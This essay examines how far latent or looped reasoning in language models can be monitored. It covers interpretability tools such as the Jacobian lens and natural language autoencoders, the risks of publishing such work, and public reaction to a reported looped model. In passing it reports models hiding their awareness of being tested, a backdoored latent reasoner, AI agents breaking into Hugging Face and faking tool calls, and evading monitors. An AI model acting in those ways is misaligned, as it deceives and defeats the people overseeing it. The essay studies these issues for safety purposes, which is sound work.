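Monitorability on the other five tasks changed little. Ouro was trained with four loops, so running it with eight goes beyond its training, although it still solved most tasks about as often. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with unlooped ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models were generally harder to monitor. That comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in training data and methods. Both results fit the view that shallow looping does limited damage to monitoring, but they also give some reason to worry about raising the number of loops later.

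### From the Jacobian lens to looped models

Better tools may show more than the logit lens could. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built it for ordinary transformers. The logit lens assumes that an early vector already has the form that the output layer expects. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change in that vector would affect a later one, averaged over many texts:

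J = average of ∂(later vector) / ∂(earlier vector)

It then multiplies the early vector by J and decodes the result into tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues used this lens to find a small set of concepts that a model can put into words and use flexibly. They call this set the J-space. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

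This is encouraging for monitoring, because it suggests that deliberate reasoning passes through concepts people can name even when the model doesn't write them down. But most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) also shows mathematically that the lens favours features whose influence, roughly speaking, grows consistently as they move through the network, so it might miss a harmful computation without that property.

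*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested whether the Jacobian lens works on Huginn and the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, using Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model, for comparison. One prompt asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, without naming Italy. In Qwen, the lens could carry the concept of Italy across 39 layers. In Ouro, it worked within a loop but failed whenever it had to cross into the next.

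The failure would have been easy to misread. A lens aimed at Ouro's final output, the usual target in an ordinary model, showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. Wang and Reid attribute the difference to Ouro's training, which rewards the model for a decodable state at the end of every loop. Each loop turns its conclusions into something close to words, and the next loop translates them back into its own internal form, a translation that a single average can't capture.

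In Huginn, the lens worked across only about two loops, so the researchers fitted one for the end of each loop. Because every loop uses the same weights, lenses fitted at matching points in different loops were almost identical, and a team may be able to fit one and reuse it. Huginn also showed why a monitor needs several kinds of test. The model could name concepts it had computed itself 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never named a concept that the researchers had planted. A team that relied on planted concepts to check a reading tool might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to read.

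Wang and Reid found nameable concepts in Huginn throughout its 16 loops. This supports Lu and colleagues' warning that better tools might find more. It doesn't contradict their own findings, because they were looking for an orderly sequence of steps.

### Translating vectors into sentences

A list of words can show that a model is representing Italy, but it may not show what the model intends to do about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that produces whole explanations. An activation is any vector that a model computes internally. The method trains two modules together:

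1. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of it in English.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ.
3. Training rewards the pair when ĥ points in nearly the same direction as h.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the goal is to maximise cos(ĥ, h), which equals 1 when the reconstructed direction ĥ exactly matches the original h. The reconstructor can't find the right direction from a vague description, so the verbalizer has to include specific information. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the autoencoders recovered about 60 to 80% of the variation in activations for three Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

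Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the technique revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A personal blog, monkfrom.earth, gives second-hand figures for an unnamed Claude model. The model showed awareness of testing on 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations, but it rarely mentioned this in its written reasoning. If the technique's descriptions of the model's thoughts were right, the auditors learned something important that they would usually have missed by monitoring only the chain of thought.

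It is hard to tell whether a description is right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by making one claim in a description false. The original descriptions picked out the correct activation from a set of 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance. Falsifying a claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, while swapping in the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, and a description can do that while getting an important detail wrong. The difference between "planning to report the error" and "planning to hide the error" matters a lot to an auditor, but the two descriptions might receive nearly the same reward.

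Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't necessarily make its descriptions more useful for auditing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a model had hidden knowledge, had been misled by a hint or had silently fabricated something. Every score improved early in training, but some audit scores later got worse. Combining information from several layers and positions, and training to reduce false claims, improved the results.

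These methods could help with a problem that has held back work on latent reasoners. The project described in the oracle notes needed vectors with correct descriptions but had no way to get them. An autoencoder can learn from the vectors alone after its first training stage, but in that stage both modules train on summaries of the text before each activation. Four steps into a Coconut model's latent reasoning, the only text before the vector is the question, so a summary would not cover what the model has worked out since. The deleted written steps could replace the summaries for Coconut, but not for a latent reasoner that had learned without written steps.

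### How much of this needed new latent reasoners

Almost every tool in these studies came from work on ordinary models, which weakens the claim that safety researchers must build latent reasoners before they can make progress on monitoring. A researcher who never worked on latent reasoning could still have developed probes, the Jacobian lens or the autoencoders, and could still improve them on models that reason in text.

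Researchers couldn't have known in advance how well interpretability tools would transfer to latent reasoners. The logit lens worked well on small Coconut models but inconsistently on Huginn. A standard Jacobian lens missed most of what Ouro was representing until Wang and Reid adapted it. Without a latent reasoner to test, a monitoring team could have deployed either tool and been falsely reassured when it found nothing.

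But these studies relied on existing methods. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used published training code on small public models, and the studies of Huginn and Ouro used models that other groups had released. So far, the benefits for monitoring are a reason to keep such models available and train more of them with known methods, but a much weaker reason for safety researchers to invent a stronger latent-reasoning method.

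### From one billion parameters to a frontier model

The latent reasoners in these studies are tiny compared with frontier models, and there is one sign that larger ones may be harder to read. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the share of Coconut's solutions that they could find and verify fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's share changed by no more than 8. Size may not be the main cause of Coconut's drop, because their larger Coconut model may have had less latent reasoning to read. It scored only 35.7% on GSM8K, well below a published figure of 45.3% and not much above the 30.1% of a model that answered immediately.

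The autoencoders and the Jacobian lens can work on large ordinary models, so a change in training may be a bigger obstacle than model size. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which favors encoding the same intermediate results that a person would write. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their encouraging findings may result from this training and may not hold for models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Reinforcement learning could move the vectors further from human reasoning steps, because it rewards whatever leads to a good answer.

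Training two latent versions of the same base model, one on written steps and one only on answers, would be more useful than testing another small Coconut model. Researchers could then see how quickly each version became unreadable as they made the models larger. If only the version trained on answers did, they would know that written supervision mattered more than size.

### Matching a monitor that reads text

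The natural test of a monitor for latent reasoners is whether it catches as much as a CoT monitor catches in a text reasoner on the same tasks. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* comes closest to making this comparison. It used versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained to answer immediately, reason in text or reason in vectors. Each question included its correct answer, presented as a hint from the user, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

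They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of reliance on the hint than to a randomly chosen case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows results on the datasets used to train the monitors and on new ones. (Subtracting the reported changes from the scores on new data gives the figures for familiar data, to within about 0.01.)

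| Model and monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Questions, familiar | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reasoner, trained monitor reads the reasoning | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Text reasoner, probe on the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, trained monitor reads decoded vectors | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe on the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT (a CODI variant), probe on the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
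| No reasoning, probe on the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

On familiar mathematics problems, the latent monitors detected reliance on a hint nearly as well as the monitor that read text. The paper concludes that ease of detection depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in text. That is a fair reading of these results, but they reveal little about monitoring hidden reasoning. As the last row shows, the probe worked just as well on a model that did no reasoning before it answered. It could do this because the hint's effect was detectable in the vectors behind the answer itself, without decoding any latent thoughts.

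The text monitor's success on mathematics also has a simple explanation. When the text reasoner relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it didn't. On the more open-ended questions, the reasoning was easier to fit to the hint and the text monitor did badly, so a latent monitor could match it there without being good. The latent monitors' performance also dropped more than the text monitor's on new questions, and SIM-CoT's probe fell almost to chance.

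The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Ramjee that comes closer to the behaviour safety researchers worry about. Probes detected misaligned reasoning in a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor, even when its output looked harmless. The paper also warns that models can learn to evade probes, so a monitor that works on one model may fail on another whose training encouraged it to hide its reasoning.

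A convincing test would need to do four things that no study of latent reasoners has yet combined:

- Train a text reasoner and a latent reasoner from the same base model until they are about equally capable.
- Choose tasks where reading the chain of thought helps a lot and watching only the answer or actions doesn't. Otherwise, the test doesn't measure whether the monitor can follow latent reasoning.
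- Train the monitors on some kinds of misbehaviour and test them on others, including in models that have had training pressure to hide.
- Compare detection at the same rate of false alarms. If the text monitor catches 80% of sabotage while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent runs, the latent monitor should catch about 80% at that same 1%.

Researchers could start with public methods on models of a few billion parameters and repeat the test on larger models. If the latent monitor continues to match the text monitor, they would have good reason to think it could replace some of the protection lost when reasoning is no longer readable. If it matches the text monitor at 1 billion parameters but does worse at 8 billion, companies would have evidence against adopting the architecture before anyone had built it at frontier scale.

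## When safety work on latent reasoning improves the methods

The tests that help people monitor a latent reasoner can also help a developer build a better one. This spillover from safety work to capabilities usually starts when a team finds that a model's latent vectors are hard to read, or that the model doesn't use them, and works out why. The cause often hurts accuracy too, because a vector that carries little information is of little use to a monitor or to the model. Anyone who reads the explanation then has a good idea of what to fix, even if the team released no code.

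### SIM-CoT's repair of unstable thoughts

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) diagnosed the fault and fixed it. The team, based mainly at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted to make latent reasoning more accurate, so this isn't strictly spillover from safety work. But they found the fault with a standard interpretability tool, and a safety team could easily have found it first.

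Wei and colleagues trained Coconut on grade-school mathematics with increasing numbers of latent thoughts. Accuracy generally rose up to four thoughts, then collapsed to 12.5% with five. To find out why, they decoded the latent-thought vectors with the logit lens and looked at the eight highest-ranked tokens. In a working model, the vectors held both numbers and operators such as plus and minus. In the collapsed model, they held almost nothing but numbers, so they no longer encoded which operations to perform. The vectors had also become nearly identical to one another and had drifted away from those of ordinary words. The researchers attributed the collapse to the training, which never specified which vector should hold which step.

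Their repair adds a second model, a decoder, during training:

1. The main model produces a fixed number of latent vectors, z₁ to z_K.
2. The decoder receives each vector z_k and has to write the k-th step of the known solution, for example 12 × 3 = 36.
3. Mistakes in that step adjust the main model as well as the decoder, so the main model learns to put the step into the vector.
4. After training, the developer removes the decoder, and the model costs no more to run than before.

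Training minimises

λ₁ × (error in the decoded steps) + λ₂ × (error in the final answer)

where the two weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K problems.

| Base model | Written CoT | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 58.4% | 33.2% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
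| Llama, 3 billion | 71.5% | not given | not given | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 71.7% | not given | not given | 61.1% | 64.1% |

On GPT-2, the repaired Coconut beat written reasoning by 2.1 points while using less than half the tokens. It also stayed stable with 8 and 16 latent tokens, where the original collapsed. On the largest model, latent reasoning was still 7.6 points behind written reasoning on the same problems, but it averaged slightly higher (65.2% against 62.6%) on three other sets of mathematics problems. These results are all on school arithmetic, but they make latent reasoning somewhat more attractive to a company.

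The decoder also helps researchers read the model's reasoning, because they can reattach it after training and get a written step for each vector. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* used this to test monitors on trained SIM-CoT and CODI models that the original teams had released for mathematics. But the decoder has only learned to write steps from correct solutions, so if a vector held a plan to deceive the user, the decoder might well turn it into an ordinary-looking calculation.

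### From a test of faithfulness to higher accuracy

A more recent case began with doubts about whether latent thoughts do anything. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that steering Coconut's latent vectors barely changed its answers, and that the model relied on shortcuts in the test data. They concluded that the vectors were mostly placeholders. This gave developers a reason to be suspicious of Coconut's scores, but little help in improving the method.

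Seven months later, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, cited that work and asked when in training the problem appears. They took 405 of the ProsQA logic puzzles and changed one link in each so that the correct answer switched from A to B. A model that follows the links should switch too. They measured

responsiveness = P(answers B after the change | answered A before it)

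As training removed Coconut's second and third written steps, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% and its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When Jin and colleagues delayed removing the third step by six rounds of training, the drop in responsiveness also came six rounds later. This located the cause fairly precisely. The model stopped following the links when it lost the written step it had been learning from.

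They then tried two repairs together. They trained each latent vector to predict the first word of the concept the deleted step had reached, and mixed in earlier examples that still had written steps. On the same schedule, responsiveness rose from 0.10 without the repairs to 0.28 with them, and accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.96. The share of puzzles the model got right both before and after the change rose from about 9% to 27%. A text reasoner still did much better on that measure, at roughly 55%.

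Jin and colleagues' attempt to make latent reasoning more faithful also made it more accurate. They tested it only on GPT-2 and a single task, and they call it a proof of concept. It probably gave developers little new, since SIM-CoT had already shown ten months earlier that supervising each latent step was valuable.

Other diagnoses concern obstacles that matter more to a company. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) looks at why reinforcement learning works badly on latent vectors. One reason is that training may reward several correct routes at once and produce a blend of them. To work out (9 + 8) × 2, for example, a model might begin with 9 + 8 = 17 or with 9 × 2 = 18. A model reasoning in text picks one, but a latent vector can end up halfway between the two, which may not lead to a correct answer. The paper offers three fixes based on its diagnosis and claims stable training. If the fixes work at scale,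 they could matter far more than a few points on GSM8K, because companies get much of their current models' reasoning ability from reinforcement learning.

Some diagnoses of latent reasoning's faults suggest having the model write more text. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes Coconut's weakness in arithmetic to small errors that build up from step to step. A model that writes a token discards any small error in the vector behind it, while a latent reasoner carries the error into the next step. An obvious remedy is to make the model write something down every few steps, which would also give a monitor text to read. But a developer could also look for a way to clean up the vectors without having the model write anything. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) keeps the reasoning latent while fixing a related fault, in which Coconut's vectors for different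 questions become almost the same after two steps.

### The tests behind H3

Interpretability research had earlier contributed to H3, a language-model layer that Fu, Dao and colleagues built from state-space models in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). State-space models keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, so they need less computation to process long texts, but they were worse at language than transformers. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used tests based on interpretability research by Olsson and colleagues, who had argued that much of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt comes from looking up what followed an earlier token. In one test, the model has to recall the token that came after a special marker, and in another, it has to recall the value that goes with a given key.

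| Model | Recall after a marker | Recall by key | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues designed H3 with the two missing abilities, remembering a token and comparing it with later ones, and this closed most of the gap in perplexity. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, credits H3 with doing this first and traces later, faster software for such models partly to the H3 paper.

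H3 is weak evidence of harm, though people who worry about spillover often cite it. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post on the H3 paper, one commenter knew of no capability gain from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. The commenter added that we learn little from each case because so few advances last, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

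### Two clocks

Whether spillover does net harm depends on what else the same publication speeds up. The earlier calculation for abstention also works in reverse. If companies will deploy latent reasoners in T_c months, adequate monitors will be ready in T_m months, and publishing a result brings these dates forward by a and b months, the period without adequate monitors becomes

(T_m − T_c) + a − b

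The period shrinks only if b is larger than a. With T_c = 12 and T_m = 24, for example, the period would last 12 months if nobody published.

| Result published | a | b | Deployment | Monitors ready | Unmonitored period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Helps monitors more | 0.5 | 2 | Month 11.5 | Month 22 | 10.5 months |
| Helps developers more | 2 | 0.5 | Month 10 | Month 23.5 | 13.5 months |

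All of these numbers are invented. Given the estimates of how much delay abstaining would cause, an ordinary paper's a is probably hours or days, and its b may be no bigger. The assumption that monitors arrive second is more realistic than the numbers, given the Frontier Model Forum's view that interpretability can't yet replace CoT monitoring. If monitors were ready first, there would be no unmonitored period to shorten, and a large b would be worth much less.

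The model also takes for granted that adequate monitors will arrive, and they may not. Let q be the probability that they never do. Over any fixed stretch of years that includes both dates, publishing changes the expected unmonitored time by

a − (1 − q) × b

With a = 0.5 and b = 2, publishing stops helping once q reaches 75%. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, it stops helping at 33%. Someone who is pessimistic about reading latent vectors should therefore be stricter about publishing, unless the result makes success more likely. Raising the chance of success could be the result's most important effect. In the five-year example above, the unmonitored time is 12 months if monitors arrive and 48 if they don't, so cutting q by five percentage points saves about 1.8 months on average, nearly as much as b = 2 does.

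Another problem is that a company can adopt a published training method and ignore the published monitor, particularly if the method saves money and the monitor costs money. Suppose the new monitor covers only half of all use of latent reasoners. In the favourable case, the monitored half gains 1.5 months, the other half loses 0.5, and the average gain falls to 0.5 months. The losses may also fall on the least careful companies, which people worry about most.

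Earlier deployment can do harm even when the unmonitored period gets shorter. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three reasons for wanting a technology later, and the two clocks capture only ordering. If latent reasoners arrive two months early, laws, security measures and other safeguards already under way have two months less to mature. A result that persuaded many companies to switch at once would also make the change more abrupt. However, an unmonitored month with today's models may be less dangerous than one with much stronger models, so an earlier unmonitored period could do less damage than a later one of the same length.

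### Sorting results by what they speed up

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post that collects several researchers' views, suggests that results which help only monitors are probably rare, because a tool that gives real insight into a model tends to help with both safety and capability. SIM-CoT fits that view well. Even so, the ratio of b to a probably differs between kinds of output. The ratings below are judgements, as nobody has measured a or b.

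| Output | Likely a | Likely b | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipes | Large if they remove a major obstacle, otherwise small | Small to moderate | Hold back the first kind, or share it selectively |
| Scaling results | Large if encouraging, below zero if discouraging | Small to moderate | Share encouraging ones selectively at first |
| Failure diagnoses | Small for a symptom, moderate to large for a cause | Moderate | Publish the symptom, then review the cause |
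| Decoders | Small for a finished model, moderate if part of training | Large | Usually publish |
| Evaluations | Small if they test monitors, larger if they test abilities | Large if they test monitors | Publish tests of monitors |
| Negative results | Small, sometimes below zero | Moderate | Publish |

People building monitors rarely need the best training recipe, because they could get much of the benefit from a small trained model and the written steps that its vectors replaced. A recipe that made reinforcement learning work on latent vectors would also help them, by producing models more like the ones companies might deploy, but it would probably help the companies more.

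Monitoring teams benefit from an encouraging scaling result because they learn which design to prepare for, and researchers could brief them privately without tempting more companies to invest. But if researchers published only discouraging results, others who noticed could infer from silence that a result was encouraging, and they would have reason to trust the published results less.

It is hardest to decide what to publish when safety work diagnoses a failure. Jin and colleagues point out that low responsiveness at the end of training is compatible with many remedies, while when it falls shows where to add the new training signal. A safety team could report that a model's latent thoughts don't drive its answers, which is what a monitoring team most needs to know, and think harder before explaining which part of the training is to blame. Withholding the cause makes the finding harder to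 check, so there is a good case for it only when the fix looks valuable and others seem unlikely to find it soon.

SIM-CoT's accuracy gains came from training the model and the decoder together. Fitting a decoder to a finished model doesn't change the model, so it gives developers only a better tool for finding faults. This helps them somewhat, as the diagnosis of Coconut's collapse shows, but the help seems small compared with the benefit of readable output for monitoring.

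H3's designers used tests of missing abilities as a list of things to build, so not every evaluation should be treated as harmless. A test of whether a monitor can detect sabotage gives an engineer much less such guidance, although a developer could misuse the test by training a model until it passes.

Negative results can also lead to repairs, as the work of Zhang and colleagues did. But finding the cause took a second study, and in the meantime the result may have discouraged some developers and stopped some monitoring teams from trusting vectors that do little. Those benefits seem to justify the risk of a later repair.

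These defaults can't replace examining each result. Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has written that his team considers no research area "blanket safe to publish" and sends difficult cases to a formal review. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first. It also predicts that a few publishing decisions will account for most of the impact, so a team that has released five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of releasing a major one. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers it quotes, thinks newcomers worry about this far too much and that the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish. He says that if a result would be harmful to publish, the team probably should have worked on something else.

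## The costs of warning publicly about latent reasoning

A public warning about latent reasoning doesn't tell developers how to implement it, but it can still do harm. It may interest a company in a method it would otherwise have ignored. It may also make the people who gave it look foolish, so that fewer people listen to them next time. Saying less reduces the first risk, but avoiding the second mostly requires accuracy.

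### When attention to a known idea is dangerous

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* describes the attention hazard, in which drawing notice to a potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already known. Someone looking for a way to do harm has many options to sort through, and worried experts who keep discussing one of them make it easier to pick out. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, since people may conclude that it is valuable.

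AI companies aren't looking for ways to do harm, but they are looking for ways to make models better and cheaper, and warnings about neuralese tend to explain why it might do both. The chance that a company pursues a method is roughly

a × m

where a is the chance that the people who choose its designs have seriously noticed the method, and m is the chance that they pursue it once they have. A warning can change either number. The figures below are invented.

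| Situation | a, before and after | m, before and after | Change in the chance of pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure idea | 10% → 90% | 30% → 30% | +24 points |
| Idea that builders already know | 95% → 99% | 30% → 30% | +1 point |
| Known idea that a rival seems to be using | 95% → 99% | 30% → 45% | +16 points |
| Known idea that now looks costly to adopt | 95% → 99% | 30% → 25% | −4 points |

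The hazard is large when few people know the idea and the audience includes people who can act on it. If builders already know the idea, a warning can still make them more interested in it, or discourage them as intended.

### From Coconut to Astra

The early forum posts on Coconut posed little attention hazard. Biddulph wrote his in early 2025, after Meta's researchers had published the method, and anyone at another company who read his post could just as easily have read the paper.

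*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and two others published in April 2025, reached far more people. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain gives its model "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027, as one of several breakthroughs. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes its explanation that a model reasoning in text is like a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing notes to know what is going on, and that neuralese would let the model remember its thoughts directly. Of the early warnings, this one best fits Bostrom's category, because it made the technique sound attractive and connected it with winning a race.

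But OpenAI reportedly used looping, which isn't the technique *AI 2027* describes. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, written the day after the September 2026 leak about Astra, The Information compared OpenAI's approach to one that Geiping and colleagues published two months before *AI 2027* appeared. This is some evidence that the scenario didn't supply the idea, though a scenario could also raise general interest in hidden reasoning and leave engineers to find a version that works.

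The position paper of July 2025 warned specifically about looping, but OpenAI's Pachocki co-wrote it, so he at least didn't need the published version to draw his attention to the method. The paper may have had more effect on managers elsewhere, but nobody has shown that it did.

The topic drew far more attention in September 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) described "neuralese" as a way to speed up a model's thinking. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, Olson wrote that models could be more powerful and cheaper to run if they revealed less of their working, and that OpenAI had started an arms race. An executive who had never heard of looping could learn from the column that a rival had found a commercial advantage, though the executive's engineers would already have known the technique. As Olson notes,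 academics had studied the broader idea for years, and the word "neuralese" goes back to a 2017 project at the University of California, Berkeley, on the numerical messages that AI agents send one another.

### Carroll's objection and the reply

*What is neuralese?*, an essay written within a day of the leak, paraphrases one kind of response from OpenAI: aren't the critics afraid of "manifesting" the thing they hate? Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, argued more narrowly in a post quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* that a race to the bottom in monitorability over "a false belief that OpenAI is using neuralese models would be incredibly stupid".

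*What is neuralese?* accepts that people who spread a frightening message are partly responsible for its effects and shouldn't overdramatise. But it holds the people building the technology far more responsible. It also argues that builders at frontier companies know much more about neuralese than the public, in some cases because they are working on it. Journalists, outside researchers and legislators need the information to understand the risk and call for rules.

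*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes a similar complaint about the idea that stories of hostile AI help make AI hostile because companies train models on them. The essay says that this idea pressures critics to keep quiet and shifts responsibility from the companies that choose the training data to the critics.

The reply works well against the general worry about manifesting, since a warning can hardly introduce engineers to a technique they already study. But it doesn't address Carroll's fear. Engineers at rival companies knew what neuralese was but not what OpenAI had built, and a mistaken belief about that could make them more willing to give up readable reasoning themselves. His fear corresponds to the row in the table above where a rival seems to be using the method, and the danger in that case is still substantial.

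Still, only OpenAI had the facts to correct such a belief. Pachocki gave a figure for Astra's depth about four hours after the story broke, so the company could presumably have given it earlier. Carroll's objection is a good reason for critics to be careful about what they claim, and at least as good a reason for companies to disclose their architectures before they leak.

### How the alarm compared with the facts

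Warnings about neuralese had damaged people's credibility long before Astra. Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that some critics accused *AI 2027* of misleading readers with a hypothetical technology. The critics had a point at the time. Later in 2025, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* still reported that considerable effort had not produced a neuralese model that worked at scale. If no kind of recurrence had ever worked at scale, *AI 2027* would have looked as though it had frightened people with science fiction.

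The leak created the opposite risk, that people would claim too much because the prediction seemed to have come true. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim reports that Kokotajlo first responded only with expletives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that if the report was right, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

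Greenblatt's full post was mainly about what companies might build next, and it was more careful than its most quoted line. To explain his concern, he cited an incident he had helped investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had also faked some of their tool calls (requests to other software). He argued that, with extensive hidden reasoning, the agents could have built up an elaborate false account of events without revealing it in their text.

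Pachocki's answer, that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, changed several minds. Larsen had taken the leak as a sign that events were moving faster than in *AI 2027*, but he called the clarification "great news". He still insisted that companies shouldn't go further in this direction without much better tools. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to work on an industry-wide standard. Greenblatt was less reassured, because OpenAI might be able to increase the depth later.

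The alarm combined several claims, which have fared differently.

| Claim | How it looks now |
|---|---|
| Astra reasons at length without text | Probably false, if Pachocki's figure is right |
| Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models | True, by OpenAI's own tests |
| Looping caused most of the decline | Unsupported, and OpenAI denies it |
| Later models will loop many more times | Unknown |

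The decline in monitorability doesn't by itself show that the claim about looping was right. Greenblatt made a better-founded complaint after Astra's launch. Semafor quoted him saying that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Testers can measure that ability whatever the model's architecture.

Experts also disagree about how harmful doubling a model's depth would be. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the situation as less gloomy than the first reactions suggested. According to the post, twice GPT-4's depth probably would not be enough for a model to devise a reliable way of faking tool calls, but 10 or 20 times might be. The post also cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage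 tests.

Another figure in the post is less comforting. Experiments with open-weight models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the length of task that a model can do without writing anything down. Taken literally, doubling the layers would multiply that length by

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6

The writer has little confidence in the exact number and expects loops to add less than new layers do, but the estimate still shows why "only a factor of two" may not be harmless. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reports that the specialists he consulted think a limit on depth gives real assurance only when it is very low.

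Concern was justified, but "worst to date" was too strong even on the first evening, because the original article said that OpenAI was limiting the technique. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the non-profit Nightingale, also overstated a justified concern by telling Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Astra hadn't caused a complete loss of readable reasoning, which might well be worse than one break-in because it would hamper the investigation of every later one.

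### Dismissal, and a dispute over a word

Some technically informed people became dismissive. Raschka offered to "debunk" the hype and pointed out that he had described a small looped model, Nanbeige, two months earlier. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that the safety community relied too much on "thought-terminating taboos". Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI, called the episode a "panic over the false claim" that the company was using neuralese, and said it showed the need for independent audits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed about the audits but replied that until they exist, even careful people acting in good faith will sometimes argue from bad information.

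Whether the claim was false depends partly on how neuralese is defined. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* distinguishes two definitions. Under the categorical definition, which it favors, a model uses neuralese if its recurrence runs through vectors, however briefly. Under a threshold definition, a model uses neuralese only if it performs a large number of hidden steps in a row. Fabien Roger, for example, proposed a threshold of 100,000 operations. He estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400 in one pass, so a model of that depth would have to loop 250 times to reach the threshold. Astra probably falls far short of it, but arguably already uses neuralese under the categorical definition.

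The categorical rule is practical because outsiders can recognise a breach without knowing how many loops a company uses. It suits people who, in Hashim's account, see any sacrifice of monitorability for performance as "crossing the Rubicon". But it also rules out a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice, which may be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer one. Critics risk being called alarmist when they apply the categorical definition to a model and then describe the consequences of passing the threshold. They could avoid much of this criticism by saying which definition they mean and what finding would make them withdraw the warning.

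Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, avoided the problem by saying that he wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but that a slide towards large numbers of loops seemed "super bad". Nothing OpenAI has disclosed about Astra discredits that statement.

### The cost of having said nothing

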